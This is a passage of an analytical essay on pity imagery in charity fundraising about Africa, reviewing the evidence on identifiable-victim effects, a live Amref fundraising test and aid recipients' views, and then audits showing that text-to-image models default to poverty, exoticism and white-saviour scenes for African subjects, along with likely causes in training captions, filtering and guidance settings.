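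If the drop from $2.38 to $1.43 is real, it counts against the critics. The European code of 1989 asked agencies to supply context, and here adding information to the individual story removed most of its advantage. But the figures in the letter gave the scale of hunger, not its causes, so the experiment did not test the kind of context the code called for.

There is now good reason to doubt the effect itself. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, which Maier, Wong and Feldman published in 2024 and which failed. It found an effect size of .000 (95% confidence interval .000 to .003), whereas the study with 159 people had found .07 on the same measure. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, which had found a weak correlation of .05 between identifying a victim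 and giving. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated the correlation at .002.

Other researchers have had similar trouble. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In the four studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identified victims produced the expected feelings but not reliably larger donations. Kang and colleagues found the same gap between feeling and giving with sad faces. A fundraiser who judges a picture by how strongly people react to it may therefore overestimate how much it will raise.

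These findings do not show that photographs are useless. The Rokia experiment tested a picture together with a name, a story and a promise that the money would go to that particular girl, so it could not isolate the value of the picture. The failed replication removes one financial argument for showing a lone child, as well as an argument critics might want to use, that naming the people in pictures would pay for itself.

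### A live test in a fundraising mailing

In laboratory studies, participants donate small sums from money they have just received. In *Who Owns the Story?*, Crombie and Girling (2022) tested real appeals with Amref Health Africa, a health charity based in Nairobi. Four community health workers from Kibera, a very large informal settlement in the city, spent five days learning photography and designing their own fundraising leaflets. The health workers, researchers and staff then voted on which leaflet to send, and the health workers' preferences broke a tie in favour of Patrick Malachi's.

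In July 2021 Amref posted two competing leaflets, each to about 900 of its existing British supporters. Malachi wrote one of them, about elderly people who live alone in Kibera. He took the pictures himself, named everyone in them and did not ask for money. The other was a letter from the charity's chief executive about unequal access to Covid-19 vaccines, with professional photographs of Malachi at work and a clear request for a donation.

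| | Malachi's leaflet | Amref's leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who received it | 898 | 896 |
| Gifts | 88 | 110 |
| Gifts per 100 supporters | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| Total raised | £6,708 | £6,105 |
| Average gift | £76.23 | £55.50 |
| Raised per leaflet sent | £7.47 | £6.81 |

Malachi's leaflet raised £603 more than the other, or about 10%, from fewer gifts. A few large gifts could account for the extra money, and if the two leaflets were equally good at attracting gifts, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the number of gifts nearly one time in ten. One mailing therefore cannot support Crombie and Girling's claim that the research "proves without doubt" that participants can control the story and the appeal can still raise as much. The result does count against the belief that letting participants decide would be a financial disaster. The average gift rose for both leaflets compared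 with what the same groups of supporters had given before. The report gives the increases as 38% and 12%, but its own averages imply about 60% and 13%.

The test is relevant to the argument about pity images because the more distressing leaflet, Malachi's, raised more money. It asked readers whether they had ever met an elderly person who was "lonely, frustrated, sick and has no hope", and pointed to the sadness, fatigue and poverty in the pictures. Amref's leaflet showed a capable local health worker and argued from facts. However, Malachi's leaflet was written by someone who lived in the community, and the people in it were named.

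The leaflets also differed in topic, tone and quality of photography, any of which could have affected the result. Malachi's subject happened to suit the charity's older supporters. Since these supporters already gave to Amref, the result may not apply to people who don't.

### After the first gift

An agency also learns little about lasting support from a single mailing. Suppose one appeal persuades 100 people to give £20 and another persuades 80. The first raises £400 more. If 30 of the first group and 60 of the second give £20 again the next year, the second appeal will have raised £200 more in total, but an agency that compared only the first year's results would choose the first.

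Pity images could raise money today and still have this effect. Kang and colleagues found that sad faces worsen people's opinion of a campaign, which is a reason to suspect the effect, but people who think poorly of an advert may not cancel their donations. The Amref test followed only one gift per appeal, so it does not show whether the effect exists either.

These experiments were even further from measuring beliefs about Africa. A participant who puts $2 in an envelope for Rokia may or may not come away thinking that all of Mali is starving, and the amount doesn't show which. The British "Images of Africa" report of 1987 did address beliefs, but people see many pictures of Africa, so it is hard to trace a belief to charity adverts in particular.

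Crombie and Girling asked donors what they had taken from Malachi's leaflet, but only seven replied. One was pleased to see the old paternalistic model give way to Africans making their own decisions. Another thought there had been little hope of help until Amref stepped in. Seven replies, all from people who had donated, are too few to show how often either reaction occurs, but the second reaction suggests that readers can see a rescuer in a story even when its author tried to leave one out.

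### What people in Africa say about the pictures

Both sides in this debate claim to speak for the people in the pictures. Radi-Aid, a Norwegian campaign group, published research by David Girling that asked people in communities that receive aid about pictures from campaigns by organisations including Oxfam, Save the Children and Unicef. According to the Photography Ethics Centre's *Aid recipients call for more dignity and diversity in INGO campaigns* (2018), 74 people took part in 12 focus groups in Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, South Africa, Uganda and Zambia.

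Most respondents found the pictures accurate, SABC News reported, which supports the agencies' defence that the images show real conditions. But respondents worried about what viewers would conclude. A 22-year-old Ugandan woman expected them to think that "literally the whole of Africa" was in a sorry state, and an Ethiopian man of the same age said it looked "as if we are always begging". Every picture in a campaign can be true while the collection misleads, as with the run-down Nigerian houses. These comments are evidence of respondents' fears about donors, and don't show what donors actually believe.

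The respondents mostly wanted agencies to add pictures, though many did want to rule out nudity and violence. Radi-Aid's *Which Image Do You Prefer?* records requests for parents, grandparents, local development workers and doctors as well as children, and for more of the stories behind the pictures. This suggests that many respondents would accept a campaign that included a hungry child among several other people, and that replacing every sign of hardship with a smile would not meet their requests.

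The 74 respondents cannot represent six countries, and they were mostly judging pictures of strangers. Save the Children's research on its own image-making, which involved 39 interviews and 21 focus groups, dealt more directly with the experience of being photographed. In a passage reproduced by The Communication Initiative, the researchers accept that agencies should look for different ways to show suffering, but warn against relying on this to solve the problem of dignity. For the people who contributed pictures and stories, dignity meant having a choice in how they appeared and understanding what the picture was for.

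Repha Kutai, a health worker in Kibera, told Crombie and Girling that many NGOs take photographs and never report back, which makes residents afraid. Residents had told the health workers that giving consent to outsiders felt intimidating, and that they were more comfortable with a photographer from their own community. The health workers still found the consent process onerous, although Kutai said that having a form had really helped. This is second-hand evidence from three interviews, but it fits an account by Kennedy Odede, who grew up in Kibera and later founded a charity there. At 16, when he had not eaten for two days, Odede "felt like a tiger in a cage" after a white woman photographed him washing dishes outside his home and moved on before he could speak.

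These accounts suggest a way to judge a picture without first deciding how much indignity a donation justifies. In *The sweetest songs*, MacQuillin and Crombie (2022) propose asking whether the people shown had a voice and some control over how they appeared. Malachi's leaflet does well by that standard despite its sad subject, while a stock photograph of a laughing child may do badly. The proposal addresses the wrong done to the person in the picture better than it addresses stereotypes, because an elderly man in Kibera can agree to appear in a leaflet but can't consent on behalf of everyone else in Africa to what its readers assume about them.

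## What image generators show when asked for African subjects

Nobody poses for an AI-generated picture, so the questions of consent and control that residents of Kibera raised mostly don't apply. It still matters what strangers assume about Africa from the picture, perhaps more than before, because one model can show millions of people much the same scene.

Critics tend to use "bias" for every fault in these pictures, including the deprivation default, under-representation, exoticism and failure to follow the prompt. A model can have one of these faults without the others, so the evidence is easier to weigh when the deprivation default is considered separately.

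### Deprivation and its neighbours

The best evidence of a deprivation default, a tendency to add hardship that is not in the prompt, comes from running a plain prompt many times and changing only the country. A single crumbling house generated from "a photo of a house in Nigeria" is weak evidence, and one generated from "a photo of a derelict house in Nigeria" is no evidence, because the prompt specifies the disrepair. The comparison between countries is needed because if the same model's houses in Norway crumbled just as often, the fault would not be specific to Africa.

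In *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South looked for faults in text-to-image models. When they asked for everyday scenes from where they lived, such as streets, workplaces and home interiors, the models defaulted to poor and dirty ones. Participants from the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab also got pictures of child labour they had not asked for, so this default is not limited to Africa.

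Under-representation means that African people are missing from pictures that could have included them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) used neutral prompts for a person to make 1,600 pictures with each of two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Both models produced mostly white people, while Black, Asian and Middle Eastern people were rare and in some cases absent. Counting faces cannot detect whether a model shows African people as poor by default, and a developer could improve the count by adding more Black people in rags.

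Exoticism presents a place as strange and picturesque, through wildlife, huts, masks or ceremonial dress. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of how people judge a model's pictures of their own culture, groups from Nigeria, Uganda and three other countries complained that even clothes that did belong to their culture were too heavily patterned and did not match what people of that age or region now wear. An exotic picture can also show poverty, as a picture of a mud hut may, but it need not. Urman and colleagues gave three commercial products 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as a living room, and found that "pyramid", "sphinx" and "hieroglyph" were among the words that most distinguished the revised prompts for Egypt. Details like these can make a living room look exotic without making it look poor.

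The last related problem is failure to follow the prompt, in which a model changes something that the user did specify. Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, asked Midjourney, a commercial image generator, for an "elegant African man on the runway". In Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs*, he recalls getting back "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people". This is both a failure to follow the prompt and an example of the deprivation default, since the images showed poverty instead of the elegance he requested. If this happened regularly, it would be stronger evidence of the default than a poor man produced from a plain prompt, because the poverty appeared despite an explicit request for the opposite. But this is one user's recollection, with no count of how often it happened.

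Image generators also block some prompts and return no picture. Urman and colleagues retried each blocked prompt up to five times and still got no image for 152 of their 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3 and 105 to GPT Image 1.5. A disproportionate share of the blocked prompts were political ones about non-Western or authoritarian countries. An audit that counts only finished pictures would miss these blocked prompts.

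All of these faults differ from flattening, which happens to rich countries too. Urman and colleagues found the most flattening in their Swiss and Nordic contexts. At least one of the ten most distinctive words for these contexts, among them "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77–96% of the revised prompts, whatever the topic. In *Back to the Communities*, Swiss participants judged every picture of their country stereotypical and none demeaning, whereas Ugandan participants judged 60% of theirs demeaning, the highest share of any group. The complaint about African subjects is therefore more about which features recur than about repetition itself.

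### Black doctors and white children

The best-known test of how image generators depict African subjects tried to reverse the white saviour image. In 2023 the social scientists Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens asked Midjourney 5.1, then a new version, for Black African doctors caring for white children. They tried many wordings, including some that mentioned food, vaccines or medicine. One prompt, quoted by the Ethox Centre at the University of Oxford, was "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism". It produced a picture of a white doctor helping Black children. According to *Perpetuating Prejudice*, a press release from Peeters Grietens's employer, the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, the team made more than 300 attempts and the patients had dark skin every time.

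Alenichev gave more detailed counts in the interview that Michigan Public carried. The three researchers also published Midjourney 5.2's results for two more prompts in *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (Africa Is a Country, 2024).

| What the prompt asked for | Pictures | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|---|
| Black African doctors treating white children | over 350 | 22 with white doctors; none with a Black doctor and a white patient |
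| HIV patient receiving care | 150 | 148 Black patients and 2 white ones |
| Traditional African healers helping white children | 152 | 25 with white men in beads and bold prints; one Black healer with a white child |
| British slave trader | 100 | Black people in 96 |
| British slave owner | 100 | Black people in 81 |

Alenichev estimates that only about 6% of the pictures from the doctor prompts had white doctors, although people often cite the test as proof that AI produces white saviours. Most of the others showed a Black doctor, as the prompt asked, but the patient was also Black. A Black doctor treating a Black child is an ordinary scene that few critics of aid imagery would object to. The fault is that Midjourney could not show the less familiar scene the researchers had described.

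The doctor prompts also do not test whether the model shows deprivation by default, because they specified poor, sick or suffering children. The model did change who was shown suffering.

The 350 failures in a row suggest that Midjourney produces the requested scene less than once in a hundred attempts, since at that rate so long a run of failures would have only about a 3% chance of occurring. But the experiment lacked comparisons, and Alenichev told the interviewer that he had not designed a rigorous study. The team found that Midjourney could show Black African doctors on their own and white suffering children on their own, so the difficulty lay in combining them. Image models can confuse which description belongs to which figure even when race is not involved, as when a prompt leaves it unclear whether the cat or the otter wears the scarf. To separate that problem from a racial stereotype,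 a researcher could run the reverse prompt, for white doctors treating Black African children. If that scene came out correctly nearly every time, confusion between the figures would be a poor explanation for the failures.

The HIV prompt is better evidence about defaults, because it names neither a race nor a country. Most people with HIV live in Africa, so an accurate model would show some skew, but 148 out of 150 excludes almost everyone else. When prompted for a neutral "person", two newer models show mostly white people, whereas Midjourney showed almost only Black people when the prompt mentioned HIV. This comparison is suggestive but inexact, because the models and years differ. A model with both tendencies would under-represent Black people in general and over-represent them among the sick, and an average over all its pictures could hide the problem.

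The slave trader pictures are harder to classify. The prompt did not specify the trader's race, and the model defaulted to Black people in 96 of 100 pictures, but it did not show them as deprived. The supposed traders posed confidently, with chains that doubled as jewellery, and the supposed owners appeared in even wealthier surroundings. Midjourney also responded to "British Empire colonizes Africa" with Black colonisers and Black colonised people waving the British flag together, alongside an elephant. Africa Is a Country warns that someone who wanted to blame slavery on Africans would welcome such pictures. The results fit better with a pattern in which the topic of slavery leads the model to show Black people in whatever role the prompt mentions than with the simple idea that it always shows white people as powerful and Black people as needy.

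Later versions may produce the original scene but lose it as the user generates variations. Sadki (2026) describes a panel discussion at which Alenichev presented further Midjourney experiments. According to this account, a complex prompt eventually produced a Black doctor with white children, but as Alenichev generated successive variations, the picture began to "drift towards whiteness" until the doctor had become a white saviour. Designers rarely accept the first attempt, so a user who starts with an acceptable picture and asks for small changes could end up with the stereotype again.

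### An elephant and a volunteer

*The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) discusses two pictures that Midjourney 5.1 made from the short prompt "doctors help children in Africa". In one, an elephant takes the doctor's place and watches over the children. The other is a white saviour image. The prompt mentions neither animals nor race, so the model supplied both. But the word "help" suggests need, which makes the prompt less neutral than one for a house or a street.

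Alenichev and colleagues connect the elephant with a long tradition of showing Africa as a savannah where people and animals live in harmony. Delta Air Lines used a giraffe to represent Ghana in a 2014 tweet, although Ghana has no giraffes. An analysis of 50 films made over a century found three recurring versions of the continent: a wild Africa without towns, an exotic colonial city of street markets, and a city of poverty, corruption and violence. In less than a minute of searching online, the researchers found a volunteering website that offered "rural villages" in Kenya and elephants as part of the "real Ghana experience". Some people in Africa also stage such scenes for tourists, a practice scholars call autoexoticism, so a local source does not guarantee a realistic picture.

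The peaceful savannah and the starving village both leave out modern life. Kingori told the interviewer that the Midjourney pictures gave no sense of modernity in Africa. An audit that only rated wealth could miss this. A picture of a doctor in a spotless coat beside a healthy giraffe might score well for both affluence and upkeep, but it would still be an absurd illustration of a clinic in Accra. *The elephant in the room* is a commentary with two example pictures and no counts, so it shows what Midjourney could produce but not how often.

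Google's Nano Banana Pro, a newer image model than Midjourney 5.1, has shown a similar default. In December 2025 The Guardian reported on a test that used the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa". All but two of the pictures showed a white woman as the volunteer, and some included the logos of real charities. The prompt didn't specify the volunteer's race or sex and could equally describe an African volunteer. This makes the test a clearer example of a white saviour default than the doctor pictures from 2023, most of which had Black doctors.

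The logos are a further problem because they attach a named organisation to a scene that it did not commission and that its own rules on images might forbid. They also suggest that the model has linked the prompt with charity photographs. However, the test is narrow evidence about African subjects in general, because the prompt asked for a scene of someone helping. It does not show whether "volunteer helps children in Norway" would also produce a white woman every time, or what Nano Banana Pro generates for an African office or a family dinner.

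### Ordinary objects in sixteen countries

Researchers began auditing ordinary subjects in earnest in 2023, using models that developers have since replaced. Bianchi and colleagues audited early image generators and reported in their title that these amplify "demographic stereotypes at large scale". Basu, Babu and Pruthi examined whether models represented different countries, and the news site Rest of World investigated national stereotypes. According to Basu and colleagues' summary of this early evidence in *GeoDiv*, pictures of some countries, such as India, were overwhelmingly poor or dilapidated, while those of others, such as Japan, looked consistently polished. The models also tended to produce a damaged car in dusty surroundings when prompted for a "photo of a car in Africa".

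*GeoDiv*, from February 2026, tries to measure the same thing on a much larger scale and, unlike the Midjourney and Nano Banana Pro tests, compares countries. Its 160,000 pictures come from three versions of Stable Diffusion (2.1, 3 Medium and 3.5) and FLUX.1-dev. The ten objects in the prompts are a backyard, a bag, a car, a chair, a cooking pot, a dog, a house, a plate of food, a shopfront and a stove, none of which suggests need or rescue.

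On the five-point scales that Basu and colleagues used, images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, averaging 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Images of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, averaging 3.53 and 4.30. The difference in affluence is large for a five-point scale, but the lower average still falls between "low" and "moderate", well above "impoverished". The typical picture in the poorer group shows a modest, slightly worn object rather than the misery of a famine appeal. The averages also combine three countries on three continents, so they support the view that generators show Nigeria as poor by default, but not that this default is specific to Africa.

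Across the four models, 77% of the car pictures for Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those for the United States had a paved one. A request for a car doesn't specify the road, so the model has to fill it in. Nigeria has many unpaved roads, and some of the difference between the countries may be accurate. But a user who wants a picture of a car in Lagos is likely to get a rural track unless the prompt rules it out.

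Many small differences point the same way:

- **Backyards:** Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3 showed no patio or deck for Nigeria, and most of the models covered the ground there only with dirt or gravel. American backyards had only grass.
- **Stoves:** Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave Nigeria, Egypt and India stoves with a single burner, and gave Britain and the United States only stoves with several.
- **Chairs:** Stable Diffusion 3 rarely put a cushion on a Nigerian chair and rarely left one off a British or American chair.
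- **Houses:** Stable Diffusion 3 surrounded Nigerian, Egyptian and Indian houses with nothing but dirt or gravel.

No single feature, such as a hard chair in a picture of Nigeria, would look wrong on its own. Together, these features add up to a consistently poorer set of belongings, which a viewer would notice only by comparing many pictures.

The models' images of Egypt combined signs of poverty with a stereotyped look. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed 99% of Egyptian houses as stone, whereas 88% of British houses were brick. Most of the Egyptian houses also had flat roofs. Basu and colleagues did not measure exoticism itself, but the stone houses have something in common with the pyramids and sphinxes favoured in revised prompts.

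Average scores varied more by model than by country. Across all countries, FLUX.1's pictures averaged 3.82 for affluence and 4.73 for maintenance, compared with 2.41 and 3.23 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The 1.41-point difference in affluence between the models is larger than the 1.22-point difference between the richest and poorest groups of countries. National differences were also less apparent in FLUX.1's pictures, so image models do not inevitably depict deprivation by default.

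FLUX.1 reached this result by making nearly everything look new. Its diversity score for maintenance was only 0.15, and its houses always had several storeys, a porch and a chimney, which few houses in Nigeria need. It usually put a lawn in Nigerian backyards, where the other models showed hardly any grass. The high average rating can hide this sameness, as well as some remaining signs of deprivation. FLUX.1 normally put cars on paved surfaces but tended to use unpaved ones for Nigeria and Egypt, and it always lit its shopfronts except in Nigeria.

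### Why variety and wealth need separate measures

The diversity score that Basu and colleagues use builds on the Hill number, which ecologists devised to compare the variety of species in different places. Suppose a model's pictures of houses fall into the five levels of affluence, from impoverished to luxury, in shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. With natural logarithms, the calculation is:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

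Hill number = e^H ≈ 2.45

diversity score = (2.45 − 1) / (5 − 1) ≈ 0.36

So the houses are about as varied as if they were spread evenly over two and a half of the five levels. If the shares were reversed, so that 60% of the houses were luxurious and none fell below moderate, the score would still be 0.36, because the formula uses only the sizes of the shares, not the levels they belong to. The average level, however, would rise from 1.5 to 4.5.

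The average diversity score for affluence in *GeoDiv* was also 0.36, and the countries with the most varied pictures were often not the ones that looked richest. When Basu and colleagues averaged diversity in affluence, maintenance, objects and backgrounds, Egypt scored highest of the sixteen countries (0.41), and Nigeria (0.39) scored slightly above the United States (0.37) and the United Kingdom (0.36). The pictures of Nigeria still looked poorer, but only the average ratings and the individual details show this.

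Another weakness of the Hill number is that it treats all categories as equally different. A country whose pictured houses are half impoverished and half low in affluence scores 0.25, the same as a country whose pictured houses are half impoverished and half luxurious, although the second set shows a much wider range of wealth. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) uses a version of the measure that accounts for similarity. It applies this version to landmarks, so two churches add less variety than a church and an opera house. The same correction would suit levels of wealth, which have a natural order.

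Basu and colleagues also applied their method to GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken by people in many countries, which provides a baseline for the scores. The real objects were more varied in appearance than the generated ones (0.60 compared with 0.44) and much more varied in their state of repair (0.61 compared with an average of about 0.34), but only slightly more varied in affluence. The low variety in wealth is therefore weak evidence against the models on its own, and the missing mix of worn and well-kept objects is better evidence.

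The comparison with GeoDE also shows an effect of the prompt. In GeoDE's real photographs, 96% of cooking pots were indoors, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 put 99% of its cooking pots outdoors and did much the same with chairs. Perhaps the phrase "in Nigeria" or "in Japan" leads the model to show some of the country, which is hard to do in a kitchen. A pot on the ground outside tends to look poorer than the same pot on a stove, so the wording may have lowered some affluence ratings. Every country had the same prompt template, so this would not explain why Nigeria looked poorer than Japan, but a prompt such as "a Nigerian family's kitchen" might produce a smaller gap.

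### How far the evidence reaches

*GeoDiv*, the largest study of African subjects, tested open models without prompt revision, which most people do not use directly. The tests of Midjourney and Nano Banana Pro used a few prompts and at most a few hundred pictures each. Urman and colleagues ran thousands of everyday prompts through commercial products but did not rate how much poverty the pictures showed. All of these studies found that image generators add features that users did not request. But the 77% figure for Nigerian roads cannot be assumed to hold for a product that first rewrites "a car in Nigeria" into a paragraph.

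*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tests models including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, both released in 2026, and compares single photographs with storyboards and comics. With English prompts, Nano Banana 2's storyboards were biased more often than its photographs, by 17.4 percentage points, and its comics by 27.5 points. Its photographs were also more biased with Korean prompts than with English ones. These results concern social stereotypes in general, but they suggest that *GeoDiv*'s method, which uses English prompts for "a photo of" something, may produce less biased images than other prompts would. A charity that asks for a comic about a village clinic, or a user who writes in Swahili, might see more stereotypes than the existing figures suggest.

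The same study warns that a low bias score can be misleading. Two older open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, scored near zero largely because they followed instructions poorly. A model that can't draw the requested scene can't draw a stereotyped version of it either. Audits of African subjects should therefore report how often a model's images match the prompt, as well as what the model adds.

Newer models do not necessarily produce more varied images. In *GeoDiv*, the overall diversity score fell from 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.35 for version 3.5, and FLUX.1 scored 0.32. Liu and colleagues asked several OpenAI models for a picture of Vienna 30 times each and found that older models could be more varied despite their lower picture quality. The same few Vienna landmarks kept appearing. Better picture quality may also make a stereotype more persuasive, since viewers are less likely to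 dismiss a sharp, realistic scene than a smudged one.

The studies also have wide geographical gaps. Nigeria and Egypt are the only African countries in *GeoDiv*. Urman and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers at most one country in some regions, including sub-Saharan Africa. The Midjourney and Nano Banana Pro tests often used prompts for "Africa" or "African" people without naming a country. Such prompts are common enough to deserve testing, but they invite a generic picture and can't show whether a model distinguishes Senegal from Botswana.

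Automatic rating would be an inexpensive way to fill some of these gaps. Basu and colleagues put the cost of rating affluence and maintenance at about $9.46 per 250 pictures. At that price, rating 250 pictures of each of ten objects for each of Africa's 54 countries would cost about $5,100 per image model, plus the cost of generating the pictures. Recruiting people in those countries to check the ratings would be harder, given that no available raters could be found in Nigeria.

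## Where the default comes from

Audits measure what a model adds to a prompt but rarely show why. In *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues found dirt roads in generated pictures of cars in Nigeria. The roads could come from the training photographs, their captions, or settings and tuning that make a model repeat its most likely picture. A commercial product could also add them by revising the prompt. Researchers have studied each of these possible causes, but seldom in relation to African poverty.

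### Few pictures, many of them by visitors

Collections of training pictures seldom record locations, so Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, inferred them from the captions. They took up to a million captioned pictures for each of 20 common subjects, such as a house, a road or a kitchen, from each of three collections that developers use for training. A language model then picked out any place name and matched it to a country. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the English captions matched to a country, while Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%. In one of the collections, Re-LAION, a country's share of the captions correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) and only weakly with its population (0.26).

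A shortage of pictures doesn't by itself explain why generated images of Africa show poverty. South America had an even smaller share of pictures than Africa, 1.8%. More pictures also don't always bring more variety. Re-LAION has more pictures of Norway than of Mexico, but the Norwegian ones are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenery and bridges.

Scarce training data helps explain why models lack particular knowledge. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie et al., 2025) gives the example of banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. The prompt "banku" alone produced an image of a bank, and adding Ghana to the prompt produced a man. A dumpling appeared only when the prompt also said that banku was a dumpling, and it looked generic to a Ghanaian rater. Scarcity leaves open why a model with little data about a place would default to images of hardship.

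One suggestion is that outsiders took the photographs. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, collected pictures of all 54 African countries from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that supplied several well-known training collections. They compared four of the countries with European ones of similar population. Switzerland had 129,518 pictures with map coordinates, about 18 times as many as Sierra Leone's 7,303. In a sample of 2,000 pictures per country, visitors took about 2.7 pictures for every one by a local in Sierra Leone and about 0.7 in Switzerland. In the full collections, the ratios were 4.3 and 1.4. The visitor-to-local ratios rely on where photographers said they lived, so a Sierra Leonean living in London who took pictures on a trip home to see family would count as a visitor.

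The pictures offer little evidence that visitors favour huts and wildlife. Paid annotators labelled 16,000 of them, and the results for the African and European sets were nearly identical: 78% and 79% were outdoors, 90% of both were in public places, and 64% and 63% showed nature. Most of the African pictures also came from areas of middling wealth by national standards, and the fewest came from the poorest areas. Naggita and colleagues did not ask annotators how poor a scene looked, so the African pictures could still look poorer. But these results don't fit well with the explanation that models generate African slums because they were trained mostly on pictures of them.

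The most direct test compares a model with its own training pictures. Basu, Bahl and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early open model whose developers trained it on the English part of LAION, the collection from which Re-LAION derives. They generated 250 pictures for each subject and country and compared them with real pictures that had short captions. They used two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of generated pictures that closely resemble some real picture.
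- **Recall** is the share of real pictures that closely resemble some generated one.

Precision was moderate to high, but recall was close to zero, meaning that the model produced believable pictures but covered only a small part of the range in its training images. The real pictures were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones, as measured by the Vendi score. The generated Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated, while the real ones varied widely. This problem was much less pronounced for American cars. The researchers describe a similar pattern for kitchens in Morocco.

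This is good evidence that the training pictures are not the whole cause, because they included the better cars. *DIG In* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from a different comparison. The prompt "car in Africa" produced boxy four-wheel-drive vehicles in desert-like settings, and the paper attributes gaps between regions more often to stereotypes in the models than to real differences in a reference set of photographs. Neither study establishes where the variety is lost between the training data and the finished picture.

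### What a place name in a caption signals

A model learns what "in Kenya" looks like only from pictures whose captions mention Kenya. In Re-LAION, 83.0% of kitchen captions and 66.8% of car captions did not mention a place, compared with 19.8% of flag captions. If people tend to name the place when the scene seems distinctive, the pictures with place names in their captions will be an unrepresentative sample.

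An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of Kenyan kitchens, 80 with a fitted stove and 20 with an open fire. Captions mention Kenya for 4 of the stoves and 12 of the fires. From the other 76 pictures of stoves, the model would learn only what "a kitchen" looks like. If it matched the proportions in the 16 pictures it can connect with Kenya, it would draw a fire in 75% of Kenyan kitchens, although only 20% of those in the collection have one.

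The best evidence that people caption this way concerns gender. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined LAION captions for 62 occupations. Captions specified the person's gender for 68% of pictures of female mechanics and 30% of pictures of male mechanics. A prompt for "a mechanic" therefore draws mainly on pictures whose captions leave gender out, and men make up a larger share of those pictures than of all the mechanic pictures.

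This habit also distorts comparisons between models and their data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 at first seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training pictures by an average of 12.57 percentage points. When Seshadri and colleagues counted only captions that resembled the prompts and did not mention gender, the figure fell to 4.35, so part of the apparent exaggeration came from a mismatch between prompts and captions. The same problem may also affect the comparison for the dilapidated Indian cars. Limiting that comparison to short captions reduces the mismatch, but a caption such as "vintage car rally in Delhi" is still unlike "photo of a car in India".

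Nobody has done the equivalent count for African place names, so the kitchen example remains a hypothesis, but it is consistent with where models fail. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024) scored objects and backgrounds separately. The model covered 1.2 times as much of the real variety of objects in the best region as in the worst, but twice as much of the real variety of backgrounds in Southeast Asia as in Africa. The missing African backgrounds included paved streets, buildings and plain indoor scenes, the settings a caption writer has least reason to call African. The hypothesis could also explain why the cooking pots in *GeoDiv* appeared outdoors.

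Linguists call a category "marked" if people mention it explicitly and "unmarked" if they take it for granted. Some of the same asymmetry appears in CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches a picture and whose text component interprets prompts in Stable Diffusion. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that for white faces CLIP often scored "a photo of a person" higher than "a photo of a white person", in 51%, 54% and 33% of cases across three sets of faces. For Black and Asian faces, it tended to give the higher score to the label that named the race. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) found that people who wrote captions for a widely used image collection also chose different words for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned subjects, even after the study controlled for what the pictures looked like.

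CLIP may also affect which pictures a model is trained on, because developers use it to discard pictures that don't seem to match their captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) hypothesizes that this filtering removes pictures that depart from CLIP's stereotypes. A photograph of a glass office tower captioned "Africa" would be a likely candidate for removal if CLIP associates the word with savannah.

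### Settings that favour the typical picture

Once a model has learned that some scenes are likelier than others, its settings can turn a tendency into a near certainty. Guidance, the setting that controls how strongly the text steers each step, works by making two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + λ × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

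At λ = 1, the model uses the estimate it makes with the prompt. At higher values, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the prompt raises some quantity from 2 to 3, a λ of 7.5 raises it to 2 + 7.5 × 1 = 9.5. Guidance may therefore turn a mild association into a strong one. If "in Nigeria" makes a dusty road somewhat more likely, guidance may make the picture much dustier than an average photograph of Nigeria.

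*Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion at different guidance levels, generating 180 pictures for each of 27 objects in six world regions. Higher guidance usually made pictures more realistic and closer to the prompt, but less varied. Africa and West Asia generally had the worst combinations of realism and variety, and the gaps between regions widened as pictures became more realistic and less varied. One newer version, Stable Diffusion XL, brought Africa closer to Europe and the Americas, but much of this improvement disappeared in the accelerated version of the same model. Astolfi and colleagues suggest that maximising realism may worsen stereotypes. They measured variety and realism, not poverty, so the link to the dusty road is still an extrapolation.

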